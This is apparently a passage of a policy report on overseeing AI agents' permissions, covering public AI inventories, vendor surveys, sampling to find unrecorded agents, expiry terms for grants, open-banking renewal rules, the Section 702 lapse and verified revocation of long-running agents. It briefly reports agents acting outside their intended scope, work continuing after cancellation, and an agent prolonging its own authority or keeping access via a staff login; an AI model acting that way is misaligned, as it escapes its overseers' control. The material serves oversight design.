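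That label depends on the same question as the late-fee tool. A use is high-impact only if the AI's output is "the principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Brookings counted 32 uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 and downgraded in 2025, more than half of them because the AI was supposedly not the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), who works for the advocacy group Democracy Forward, criticises the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for keeping tools out of the high-risk category on the grounds that a person reviews the output. DHS could let readers check both sides' claims by publishing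 its departure rates.

DHS revised its AI inventory in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running for about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed. DHS also deleted the entry for a customer-service tool without giving a reason, and removed the risk information from another entry when it downgraded the tool. A ledger that keeps its old entries would preserve both the deleted entry and the risk information.

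The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded in October that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency had not met even minimal standards. Whichever review is right, checking existing entries for required information can't reveal a tool that was never listed.

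### The UK and Dutch registers

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires a public record for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. It is mandatory for all government departments and for other public bodies that provide public services or deal with the public.

The register grew slowly. Computer Weekly reported that in March 2024 it held seven records, and that only eight of the 32 organisations that answered a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied. A year later Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that there were only 33 records and too few departments were reporting (The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*). Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025)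 put the total at 59 that May. By November 2026 it had reached 155, according to *Document type*, a page of GOV.UK's technical documentation.

Nobody knows how many records there should be. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament in February 2026 that no single mandated mechanism counts every AI tool in operation (Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*). The government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for all tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that it kept this promise. The promise did not cover tools identified later or the departments' associated public bodies.

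Murray also explained that the standard is policy rather than law, and the government enforces it through spending controls. A team that requests money for a tool covered by the standard must first commit to publishing a record. Spending approval is a sensible place for a check, but it probably misses AI that arrives in a free update to something the department already owns.

In a letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's official publications, the justice and migration ministries say organisations should first list all their algorithms and AI systems, then decide which to publish. Systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act have priority, and ministries promised to register them all by the end of 2025. "Impactful" algorithms follow, including those that select people for checks. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions from 513 affiliated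 organisations on 5 June 2026.

A city can join without publishing any algorithm descriptions, as Maastricht had, while Amsterdam had published 69. Tilburg had published 13 and nearby Breda 2, but the dashboard can't show whether Breda uses fewer algorithms or reports fewer of them.

In the register's early years, when participation was voluntary, auditors found some of the algorithms missing from it. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* reports that the national Court of Audit found unregistered high-risk algorithms, including some for detecting fraud. Amsterdam's own auditors found that even this leading city lacked a clear picture of which algorithms it used. A government letter acknowledges that members of parliament have since submitted several motions about slow progress (Officiële bekendmakingen). For 2025, the infrastructure ministry set its units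 the modest target of publishing every high-risk system but only one impactful algorithm each, with the rest to follow by 2026 (Officiële bekendmakingen).

Unusually, the Dutch tax authority has counted what it still has to publish. A finance ministry letter in Officiële bekendmakingen reports that the authority had 84 impactful algorithms, had dealt with 39 of them (46%), and had published 35 descriptions, some covering a group of algorithms. The authority could calculate this only because it had first made an internal list. The 46% covers only the algorithms it knows about, so the true share could be lower.

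### What companies believe about their agents

The best recent evidence on private firms comes from surveys of managers, and most of the sponsors sell security products. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported on an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes, though some drop is natural because the second question is stricter. Only a quarter named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI, the lowest share for any control. The survey's funder is unclear, but its expert commentary comes from an executive at Illumio, a security company.

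A survey of 202 IT and security leaders found a wider gap. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reported that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had actually limited access to that level. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* reported that the others relied on broad standing permissions, which some rarely or never reviewed, and that 65% of respondents reported an agent acting outside its intended scope. Enterprise Management Associates ran the survey for Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents.

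Companies with similar interests also produced or funded earlier surveys from 2026. Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two-thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human* drew on 228 responses in January. Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and its chief executive used the results to argue for identity-based access controls. *AI Agents at Work 2026*, from Okta, which sells identity software, drew on responses from 292 executives and 492 office workers. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 54% of organizations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents.

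These sponsors profit if managers worry, and they can choose questions that produce worrying answers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The more useful finding is that managers are much more confident than the controls they report would justify. The city would therefore learn very little by asking its 14 managers whether the ledger was complete. BlueFlag, which examined systems instead of asking managers, found unapproved coding agents in 83% of the organisations it measured.

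### Estimating how much the ledger misses

The city can estimate the gap by drawing a random sample of decisions. It should draw the sample from results, such as payments, changed records and letters, whoever or whatever produced them. A sample from the action logs of the 120 agents in the ledger would miss any agent that nobody recorded.

1. List every decision of these kinds from the past month and put them in random order.
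2. Work down the list and find out who or what made each decision. Count it as AI-made if software chose the outcome, or if staff confirmed advice that they almost never overrule. Stop at 40 AI-made decisions.
3. For each one, look for a ledger entry that was in force that day and covers the system, its version, the action and the amount. If any of these doesn't match, the decision has no entry.

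Suppose 10 of the 40 sampled AI-made decisions have no ledger entry. The estimated share outside the ledger is then 25%. The usual margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40), or about 13 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 12% and 38%. Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples, gives 14% to 40%.

That is precise enough to show that the ledger has a serious gap, but not to track progress. If the city repeated the exercise a year later and found 5 unrecorded decisions instead of 10, the improvement could easily be luck. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take a sample of about 290 decisions. Even if a sample of 40 contained no unrecorded decisions, the true share could still be about 7%.

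The estimate also treats all decisions alike. A mail-sorting agent may make thousands of decisions for every refund, so the sample might contain no refunds. The city should draw a separate sample of decisions that move money or affect someone's rights.

Finally, the reviewers should trace the ten unrecorded decisions to their causes. Perhaps five came from the assistant on Osei's account, three from the late-fee tool and two from the new address changes in version 3.3. The city would then have three systems to deal with rather than ten separate problems. It shouldn't just write ledger entries to match what the systems already do, because then their behaviour would define their authority. Someone entitled to grant each power should decide whether the city wants it, and the city should switch it off until then.

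## Deciding which grants expire and how soon

In the invented city's ledger, the grants to the bank-details agent and the refund agent both end on 30 June 2027, a date nobody had a particular reason for choosing. A bad grant keeps running if its term is too long, but terms that are too short waste staff time on reviews and may accidentally end grants that everybody wants to keep. The city also has to decide whether anything besides a calendar date should end a grant.

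### What can end a grant

A calendar date is the simplest end point for a grant. It applies whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, so it also ends grants that have slowly stopped making sense. But the date doesn't change when circumstances do, so a grant that ends in June is still in force in March even if the supplier replaced the model in February.

If someone doesn't use an app for a few months, Android, Google's operating system for phones, cancels the sensitive permissions they gave the app, such as access to the camera, microphone and location. The app stays installed and can ask for them again the next time the person opens it. Google introduced this with Android 11 in 2020 and later extended it to phones running older versions. Users can switch it off for a particular app.

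The city could treat an agent that has been idle for 90 days the same way. It could also trim part of a grant, for example by cutting the refund agent's limit to $300 if it has paid nothing larger all year. But an agent that sends property tax bills every January would lose its permission each spring, so seasonal work needs a longer idle period. An agent that checks itself every night would never look idle, so the city should count only actions that affect a resident or a record. An idle limit also doesn't restrict busy agents, which can usually do the most damage.

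A grant with a single purpose naturally ends when its task does. The refund agent's grant could end once the agent has settled the 2,600 waiting claims. This works only if someone can tell when the task is over. A task such as "answer parking queries" has no endpoint, and an agent that judges its own progress could prolong its own authority. The city should choose an endpoint that a clerk can verify by counting, and add an expiry date in case that endpoint is never reached, much as OpenAI attached a shutdown timer to every scope.

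A grant can also end when the model or the grantor changes. Ending a grant at every monthly model update would be excessive, so the city could rerun its fixed set of old cases and end the grant only if the results differ or the agent has gained new actions. When a manager leaves, the successor takes over eight or nine agents that somebody else approved. The city could ask the successor to confirm each grant within a month, so that a current employee has approved every one.

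These end points work best together, with the grant ending at whichever comes first. Every grant should have an expiry date, because the other events may never happen.

### Why the default matters

A temporary law and a permanent one with the same contents differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing, as Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation*. Legislators can repeal a permanent law or extend a temporary one, but that takes effort, so the default strongly influences the result.

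The first US Congress debated this when deciding whether the Impost Act, a law on import duties, should expire. Some members thought an end date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the Act. Elbridge Gerry replied that without one, the president or a single house could block the repeal. James Madison proposed an end date, and Congress accepted it. If the city's refund grant has no end date, anyone who wants to stop it must persuade the revenue manager and perhaps her director, whereas an end date shifts that burden to the people who want to keep it.

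Alexander Hamilton defended the clause of the US Constitution that limits army funding to two years at a time. He argued that it would force Congress to reconsider every two years whether it needed an army, and would give opponents a chance each time to warn the public. Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously correct. Legislators may agree to a temporary law more readily than a permanent one, and then examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal.

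Gersen concludes that temporary laws work better when the first judgement is likely to be wrong, because legislators can use what they have since learned when they decide whether to renew. Permanent laws work better when the first judgement is likely to be right. A manager who approves a new kind of AI agent is largely guessing how it will behave with real residents, so the first term should be short. After two years of clean reviews, the manager knows much more, so a longer term makes sense.

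### What expiry costs

US states tried expiry on a large scale, but most of the enthusiasm soon faded. In 1976 the first state passed a "sunset" law, meant to close unneeded agencies and end unneeded regulations after periodic review, and half the states eventually followed. According to Gersen, the laws fell out of favour because agencies and legislative committees had to spend a lot on the reviews, and the benefits looked small or uncertain. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi thought the states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway.

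Kysar (2011) argues that sunsets tend not to give lawmakers the better information or flexibility that supporters promise. More recent evidence is more favourable. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports that they work best when expiry is a credible threat and renewal is an active choice rather than a habit. The gains varied a good deal between states, and the association doesn't prove that the laws caused them. For the city, the main lesson from the states is that sunsets can be costly, and it can limit the cost by giving harmless grants longer terms.

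Expiry also creates uncertainty. The residents' office can't easily plan next year's staffing if the bank-details agent may stop in June. But a permanent grant isn't certain either, since the principal can withdraw it at any time. Congress repealed the bankruptcy law of 1841 after two years, though it had no end date. The 1800 bankruptcy law was due to last five years, and Congress repealed it after three. With an end date, the office at least knows when the grant will come up for renewal.

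Another objection is that each renewal invites lobbying. The refund agent's supplier will know the date and prepare its case, while residents whose claims the agent wrongly refused may not know about the renewal. Gersen notes that legislators can gain from this, because a series of short deals may bring them more in total than one long deal. But suppliers would lobby for a permanent grant too, and would need to win only once. The city can reduce the imbalance by publishing renewal dates and collecting evidence from people other than the supplier.

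The objection that expiry discourages investment is harder to answer. Gersen considers a law that is worth v a year to somebody, when a benefit received next year is worth only a fraction δ of the same benefit today. A permanent law is worth v/(1 − δ), and a two-year law is worth v + δv. Suppose the refund work earns Supplier B $10,000 a year and δ is 0.9. A permanent grant would be worth $100,000 to the supplier and a two-year grant $19,000. If connecting the agent properly to the city's accounts costs $50,000, the supplier would pay for it only under the permanent grant.

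The gap shrinks if the supplier expects renewal. With a 90% chance of renewal every two years, the grant is worth 19,000 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.81), or about $70,000, and the connection is worth building. The city can also separate the contract from the authority, for example by agreeing to pay for the system for three years while deciding every few months what the system may do. The city may not want every investment, because an agent becomes harder to withdraw as a department builds more of its work around it.

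### Calculating a term

Longer terms save money on reviews but let faults run for longer. A simple formula, similar to the one that warehouses use to decide how often to reorder stock, can balance these costs. It needs four quantities:

- T is the length of the term in years.
- c is the cost of one review.
- λ (lambda) is the number of times a year that the grant goes wrong, on average.
- h is the yearly cost of a grant that has gone wrong, until somebody notices.

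With a term of T years, the city holds 1/T reviews a year, which cost c/T. A fault can begin at any point in the term, so on average it runs for T/2 years before the next review and costs hT/2. With λ faults a year, the harm comes to λhT/2 a year. The total yearly cost is therefore about

c/T + λhT/2

As T grows, the cost of reviews falls and the cost of harm rises. The total is lowest where a slightly longer term would add as much harm as it saves in reviews. At that point c/T² = λh/2, which gives

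T = √(2c / (λh))

For the refund agent, suppose a review takes four hours of staff time at $50 an hour, so c is $200. The agent goes wrong once every two years on average, so λ is 0.5. After that, it pays 100 wrong refunds a year, averaging $200 each, so h is $20,000 a year. The best term is √(400 / 10,000) = 0.2 years, or about 10 weeks.

Reviewing the mail-sorting agent also costs $200, but faults occur once every five years (λ = 0.2) and cost $1,000 a year in time spent redirecting letters. The best term is √(400 / 200) = 1.41 years, or about 17 months.

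The table shows what each agent would cost the city per year, in reviews and harm together, under three possible terms.

| Term | Refund agent | Mail-sorting agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 weeks | $2,000 | $1,020 |
| 1 year | $5,200 | $300 |
| 17 months | $7,212 | $283 |

An annual term for every grant would suit mail sorting well enough, but would cost $3,200 a year more than necessary for refunds. Giving every grant the refund agent's term would be worse overall, because the city would hold 600 reviews a year, costing $120,000. If 20 of its grants need 10-week terms and the other 100 can have 17-month terms, the city would hold about 170 reviews a year, costing about $34,000.

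Managers will only be able to estimate λ and h roughly, but because the formula takes a square root, errors in the estimates have a smaller effect on the term. If the true harm is four times the estimate, the term should have been half as long, but the city pays only 25% more than it would have with the right term. Managers can take a starting value for λ from the ledger's history. If they had to correct 24 of the 120 grants in the past year, the average rate is 0.2. λ should be higher for new agents, and if they go wrong four times as often as established ones, their terms should be half as long.

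### Harm that a shorter term won't prevent

The formula assumes that harm builds up until a reviewer stops it, and that the reviewer always finds the fault, though an inattentive reviewer may miss it. Some harm happens all at once. If an agent emails a resident's confidential file to a stranger, a review the next morning is too late. Suppose this would cost the city $50,000 and has a 2% chance of happening each year. The expected cost is $1,000 a year whether the term is a week or ten years, unless a reviewer spots the weakness beforehand. A narrower grant, such as one that requires a clerk to send any file containing personal data, is a better remedy than a shorter term.

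The formula also sets the term for one grant at a time. On its own, the bank-details agent might get the same 17 months as mail sorting. But together with the refund agent, it makes possible a forged-letter fraud that could cost up to $8,000 a day. If the city calculates each term separately, it will leave this harm out of both. It should estimate one value of h for the pair and give both grants the resulting shorter term.

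Grants can also fail together from a shared cause. If 40 of the city's agents run on one supplier's model, a single bad update could disrupt all of them on the same day. Even an accurate estimate of λ for each agent wouldn't reveal this risk. Having the grants expire when the model changes deals with it better than any fixed date, because it prompts the city to test the agents when the risk arises.

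### What happened when bank customers had to renew every 90 days

Open banking has been a large practical test of short terms. It lets customers share their bank data with other companies, such as an app that shows accounts at several banks on one screen. Under EU rules that took effect in September 2019, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, customers had to prove their identity to the bank when they first connected such an app, and again at least every 90 days. The check usually combines two proofs, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said one purpose was to prompt customers to reconsider whether they still wanted to share their data. In effect, each permission had a 90-day sunset clause, even if the customer had agreed to long-term access.

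Many customers didn't renew. One company lost about 13% of its active customers every 90 days, according to Open Banking's *Reducing the negative impact of 90 days re-authentication*, an options paper from the body that sets the UK's technical standards. Trade associations gave the European Banking Authority (EBA) higher figures, according to its *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022). One put the losses at up to 50% of customers, another at 20–40%, and a third at 13–65% depending on the type of business. These losses compound, so a company that loses 13% of its customers at each of four renewals keeps 57% of them after a year (0.87⁴), and one that loses 40% each time keeps 13%.

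The rule was partly meant to end sharing that people no longer wanted, so those losses don't by themselves prove that it failed. Several respondents told the EBA that customers were leaving because they had lost interest in the apps. The EBA's advisory group of banking stakeholders also said the EBA had not shown concrete evidence that change was needed.

The Paypers' *The detrimental impact of SCA and 90 day reauthentication* gives figures from one company. After day 90, 32.7% of its users did not renew, but more than half of these later logged in, which suggests that they still wanted the service. If so, more than 16% of all users lost access to something they wanted, while a slightly smaller share may have been content to let it go. Among the users who did renew, only 40% did so at day 90 and the rest reconnected later, so only about 27% of all users kept the service without a break.

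Companies that lost money under the rule supplied all of these numbers, and independent evidence is scarce. In its *Regulator Assessment* (2021), the FCA said it knew of no data that would let it predict how many fewer customers companies would lose if it changed the rule. It is fairly safe to conclude that the 90-day check interrupted many services that people wanted, but not to rely on any particular percentage.

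### How the UK and the EU loosened the rule

The FCA changed its rules in November 2021. Duncan (2021) reported that it acted on feedback from the industry, which called the requirement "onerous" and blamed it for wasted time and high drop-out rates. The new rules, in the FCA's *PS21/19* (2021), let banks stop repeating the identity check after the first connection. Instead, the app must ask the customer to reconfirm consent every 90 days, as Hogan Lovells' *SCA-RTS* explains. Customers can do this without logging in to each bank. Banks could choose whether to adopt the change, but the FCA urged them to do so soon.

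The EBA kept the identity check and doubled the interval to 180 days. It also stopped banks from demanding checks more often when customers used an app, unless the bank had justified reasons to suspect fraud or unauthorised access. Some banks had required a check every time an app fetched data, which made background services almost impossible to run. The EBA considered the added risk of fraud insignificant, partly because the exemption covered only balances and recent transactions. Some respondents wanted a term of a year or more, and others wanted no renewal, but the EBA replied that the underlying directive did not let it abolish the check. The European Commission then wrote the amendment into EU law.

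In terms of the formula, the UK reduced c, the cost of each renewal, and the EU increased T. The city can do both, but should reduce c first where possible, because easier renewals save money without letting faults last longer. For example, the ledger could fill in the renewal form with the agent's actions, its version changes and any complaints about it, leaving the manager to judge them.

Open banking also shows that people can accidentally lose grants they wanted to keep, a cost the formula leaves out. If a wanted grant has a probability q of lapsing by accident at each renewal, and such a lapse costs k, then each renewal costs c + qk instead of c. For mail sorting, a 5% chance of a $2,000 lapse would add $100 to each $200 review and lengthen the best term from 17 months to about 21. City managers will probably forget less often than bank customers, since renewing grants is part of their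 job, but the city can measure q instead of assuming it is zero.

The UK rules may change again. In July 2026 the UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation* confirmed a plan to revoke the identity-check regulations so that the FCA can write its own. The government accepted that the technical standards had reduced fraud but said they had also caused burdensome friction. It asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating for payments made by AI agents.

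### One-year limits in Australia and the United States

Australia's Consumer Data Right, which opened bank data to outside companies in 2020, limited a customer's consent to 12 months. In 2023 the government allowed business customers to consent for up to seven years but kept the 12-month limit for individuals. The longer term suits a business that expects to share its accounts with bookkeeping software for years.

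In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also chose a one-year limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, its rule requires banks with at least $850 million in assets, and some other companies, to share a customer's data with third parties the customer authorises. A third party must obtain a new authorisation to keep collecting the data after a year.

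By August 2026 the US limit had still not taken effect. A federal court was barring the CFPB from enforcing the rule when the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed (Cozen O'Connor, *Section 1033 Compliance Date*, 2026). The CFPB had begun to reconsider the rule in August 2025, when it requested comments on four issues, including who may make requests on a customer's behalf and what fees banks may charge (CFPB, *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration*, 2025). It has since sent a replacement proposal for White House review, but the text was not public as of 6 August 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review*, 2026). Experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026). The US rule therefore provides no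 evidence yet about how many customers would renew if companies asked them once a year.

### Leaving low-risk work on standing permission

Tomašev and colleagues propose leaving low-risk, reversible tasks on standing permission and applying stricter terms to irreversible ones. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry is reversible, for example, but sending the email outside the organisation is not, and deleting the database may not be. They also consider how serious a failure would be and how easily someone can check the result, and they want the level of oversight to vary with the task.

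The formula largely supports them. If a grant goes wrong once in ten years and then costs $100 a year, the best term is √(400 / 10), or more than six years. The city is unlikely to run the same model for that long, so a change of model would probably end the grant first. The date is still worth including, because a review every six years costs only about $32 a year and could reveal that someone misjudged the risk.

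Such mistakes are likely because a task can look reversible when someone considers it apart from what follows. A clerk can change a resident's bank details back, but that doesn't recover a refund already paid to a forger. Volume causes the same problem, because the parking agent can correct a wrong answer only after some of the 3,000 people who received it have paid fines. The city should therefore ask whether an action could have irreversible effects before anyone is likely to correct it.

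A reasonable compromise is to put low-risk grants on standing permission for two years, ending it earlier if the agent falls idle or its model changes materially. For the grant that goes wrong once in ten years, this would cost $110 a year in reviews and harm, compared with $63 at the best term. The extra $47 pays for checking whether the city still has the facts right.

### Staggered dates or one common date

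The city also has to decide whether its grants should expire together. If all 120 expired in June, reviewing them would take three people about a month, or 480 hours in total, and one missed deadline could stop every agent in the city. Staggered dates would spread out the work and limit the damage from a missed deadline, but managers would go back to judging each grant in isolation.

Open banking offers some evidence against scattered renewal dates. The EBA found that customers with several banks had separate 90-day cycles that often didn't line up, so someone with four banks could face 16 separate checks a year. Open Banking considered letting customers renew several permissions in one session, including those not yet due. A manager with eight or nine grants would probably welcome the same option.

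A 1979 bill by Senator Edward Kennedy offers a middle course. Gersen writes that it would have had the president and Congress review federal agencies in functional groups, on a year-by-year schedule. Congress never passed a general sunset law, so the idea remains untested at that scale. The city could group its grants by what the agents can affect, regardless of which department runs them. Grants covering bank details, refunds, identity checks and late-fee waivers would expire together because they all affect residents' money.

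If the city divided its 120 grants at random into eight groups of 15, each group would contain 105 pairs, for a total of 840, or only 12% of the 7,140 possible pairs. Grouping grants by shared records, accounts and suppliers should include many more of the harmful pairs, although some will always be split between groups.

Giving the grants in each group a common end date adds very little cost, because small departures from the best term hardly change the total cost. The city could let grants expire only at the end of a quarter. Extending the refund agent's term from 10 weeks to three months would raise its yearly cost from $2,000 to $2,050, and extending mail sorting from 17 months to 18 would add less than a dollar. The bank-details agent should have the same three-month term as the refund agent, so that one reviewer sees both entries every quarter. Their next end date would be 31 March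 2027 instead of 30 June.

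## What happens when a grant runs out

The refund agent's grant will end on 31 March 2027 unless someone renews it. By then the agent may have sent payment orders dated April to the bank, and it may be waiting for identity checks from another agent. The city has to decide beforehand what happens to this unfinished work. The United States had rules for this in one of its largest surveillance programmes, and they allowed the surveillance to continue when the law behind it expired in June 2026.

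### How surveillance outlived Section 702

In 2008, Congress enacted Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which let intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. Officials estimate there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect messages between these targets and Americans. The main objection to the programme is that the FBI can search these messages without a warrant.

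The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains how surveillance authority passed from Congress to the companies. Under the statute, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote a certification that set out how agencies would choose targets and handle the information they collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could approve a certification for up to a year. The government then issued directives ordering companies to help.

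Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, the end date Congress had set, but a transition clause provides that any order, authorisation or directive already issued "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration" of that document. According to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on the programme, the court approved the latest certifications on 17 March, so collection can continue until March 2027, about nine months after the statute expired. If the court had approved them on 11 June, collection could have continued for almost a year after expiry.

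The court also keeps its power to supervise the programme, and companies keep their protection from lawsuits. Because a certification approves procedures rather than named targets, the clause appears to preserve the whole programme, including the power to choose new targets. The public can't check the details because the government has not published the court's March order.

Once the certifications expire, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target. Each application requires the attorney general's approval and a sworn statement of the facts, and the court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Covering even 1% of the 2025 targets this way would take about 3,500 applications.

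### Whether the lapse created a real risk

Supporters of renewal feared that companies would stop cooperating. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, warned that communications companies had told Congress in 2024 that a court certification would not be enough for them to keep complying and that they would withhold data without legal protection (The Washington Times, 2026). Representative Jim Himes, his counterpart in the House, said no court had tested the theory that collection could continue.

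A court had considered a very similar theory in 2008. The law that preceded Section 702 had expired, and Yahoo refused to obey a directive issued under it. The surveillance court ruled that the law's transition clause kept the directive in force and that the court could still enforce it. A higher court upheld the decision without addressing jurisdiction. According to the Brennan Center, Congress later strengthened the clause, and a company that refuses a valid directive now risks fines of at least $250,000 a day. Warner's concern about legal protection also looks weak, because the current clause expressly preserves it for existing directives.

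In Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said the lapse of Section 702 was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could eliminate. In the same article, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center expected the court to settle any challenge quickly because it has only 30 days to do so. *The FISA Section 702 Lapse “Going Dark” Myth* (Eddington, 2026) points out that most of the NSA's overseas collection relies on a presidential order that the lapse doesn't affect. In an emergency, the attorney general can also approve surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days.

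Collection has not stopped so far, which supports those who thought the risk was small. The evidence is incomplete, because the programme is secret and a brief refusal by one company might never become public. It also covers only the period protected by the transition clause, so we can infer little from it about what the agencies would lose after March 2027.

### Where renewal stands in December 2026

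Congress routinely renews security laws, and lawmakers had seemed to be moving towards extending this one for three years without a warrant requirement. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Michigan Public reports that even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies then refused to renew the law while Pulte was his pick.

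In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702. Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office in January (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Himes also wants Congress to act before then because he expects the next one to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal in the current session without major reforms (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). In a letter, 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026).

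On 18 November, negotiators from the two chambers had still not agreed whether the bill would include it. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, treats the question as open.

The transition clause let opponents refuse a renewal they disliked in June without causing an immediate halt, so they could hold out for a warrant requirement at little risk. But it also removed most of the pressure to decide by the date in the statute. The practical deadline is now 17 March 2027, a date determined by when the court approved the certifications rather than chosen by Congress.

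### Ending everything issued under a grant

An end date is binding only if everything issued under the grant ends too. Suppose the refund agent's three-month grant runs from January to March 2027. On 30 March the agent schedules a payment for 90 days later and gives another agent a credential that lasts a year. The payment would leave the city's account on 28 June, and the credential would work until the end of March 2028, a year after the grant ended.

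The city can prevent this by making every credential, scheduled payment and sub-delegation expire no later than the ledger entry that authorised it. Nelson's delegation receipts already apply this rule to sub-agents. If the city wants some work to continue after the lapse, the ledger entry should describe that work and give it its own end date. For example, the entry could give the bank up to five working days to complete payments that the agent approved before 31 March, with a limit of $8,000 in total. This transition clause would be much narrower than the one Congress wrote.

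An end date also achieves little if the same power is available by another route. Six days before Section 702 expired, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to the Congressional Research Service, they urged him to have the agencies identify the targets they might lose and find other ways to collect intelligence on them. They also asked that the agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. In the city, the refund agent could keep paying refunds after its grant lapsed if it could still log in as Osei. Whoever closes a ledger entry should therefore check every account the agent can use.

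### Work that continues after an agent stops

An AI agent can start work that continues without it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual ways of stopping an agent don't prove that this work has stopped. The table applies that analysis to the refund agent.

| What the city sees | What it establishes | What may still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
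| The agent acknowledges a cancellation | The agent received the request or tried to stop | Queued payments go out, and other agents continue their tasks |
| The agent's program exits | One program has stopped | Jobs continue on other companies' servers |
| The login service reports that it has revoked the agent's token | The service no longer accepts that token | Credentials created with the token still work, and the bank completes orders it has accepted |

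In MCP and A2A, two protocols that agents use, cancellation is a request to stop. This is reasonable, because a task on another company's computer may already be irreversible. But a successful cancellation message doesn't prove that the work has ended. Zhu and Wang also cite earlier tests of agent software in which tasks continued after they had been cancelled or had timed out.

Their paper defines a stricter test. The source of an agent's authority is a "root", which in the city would be a ledger entry. A "carrier" is anything that can preserve or use that authority after the agent stops, such as a credential, a queued message, a timer or a sub-agent. A root is "quiescent" when no carrier can cause another protected action under it and the system has accounted for every relevant action accepted before the block took effect. Work under other grants may continue, and payments already made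 are not reversed.

In the city, the procedure would work as follows.

1. The city permanently records that the grant has ended. After this "cut", nobody can issue or widen authority under it.
2. Software lists every carrier that still depends on the grant.
3. Each system that carries out the agent's actions, such as the bank's, installs a "fence" that rejects any new order under the old grant. Orders accepted before the fence can stand, but each needs a receipt.
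4. The systems match every message sent with a record of what happened to it. Otherwise two systems could each report that they had nothing left to do while a message was travelling between them.
5. A separate program checks the evidence and reports that the grant is quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate.

The result is indeterminate whenever evidence is missing, however long the city waits, and a supplier's silence never counts as proof that its system has stopped.

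Suppose the verification agent checks identities for both refunds and parking permits, and its refund grant runs out. Shutting the agent down would interrupt its parking work, but leaving it running might let it finish refund work under its parking authority. Zhu and Wang allow a task to continue only if another current grant fully covers it and the system explicitly moves the task to that grant. The agent could therefore finish a check that also serves a parking application, but would have to stop one needed only for a refund.

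### What the tests showed

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 cases. In the central comparison, a worker program had already scheduled an action before they tried to stop it. When they only cancelled the task, the worker acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still went through in both cases. It also went through in the one case where they made the cut without installing a fence. When they made the cut and installed a fence, the fence blocked the action in both cases. The fence also held after a restart and against a program that had opened the record before the cut.

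All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified. In two cases with missing evidence, the system correctly reported an indeterminate result. A separate checking program agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

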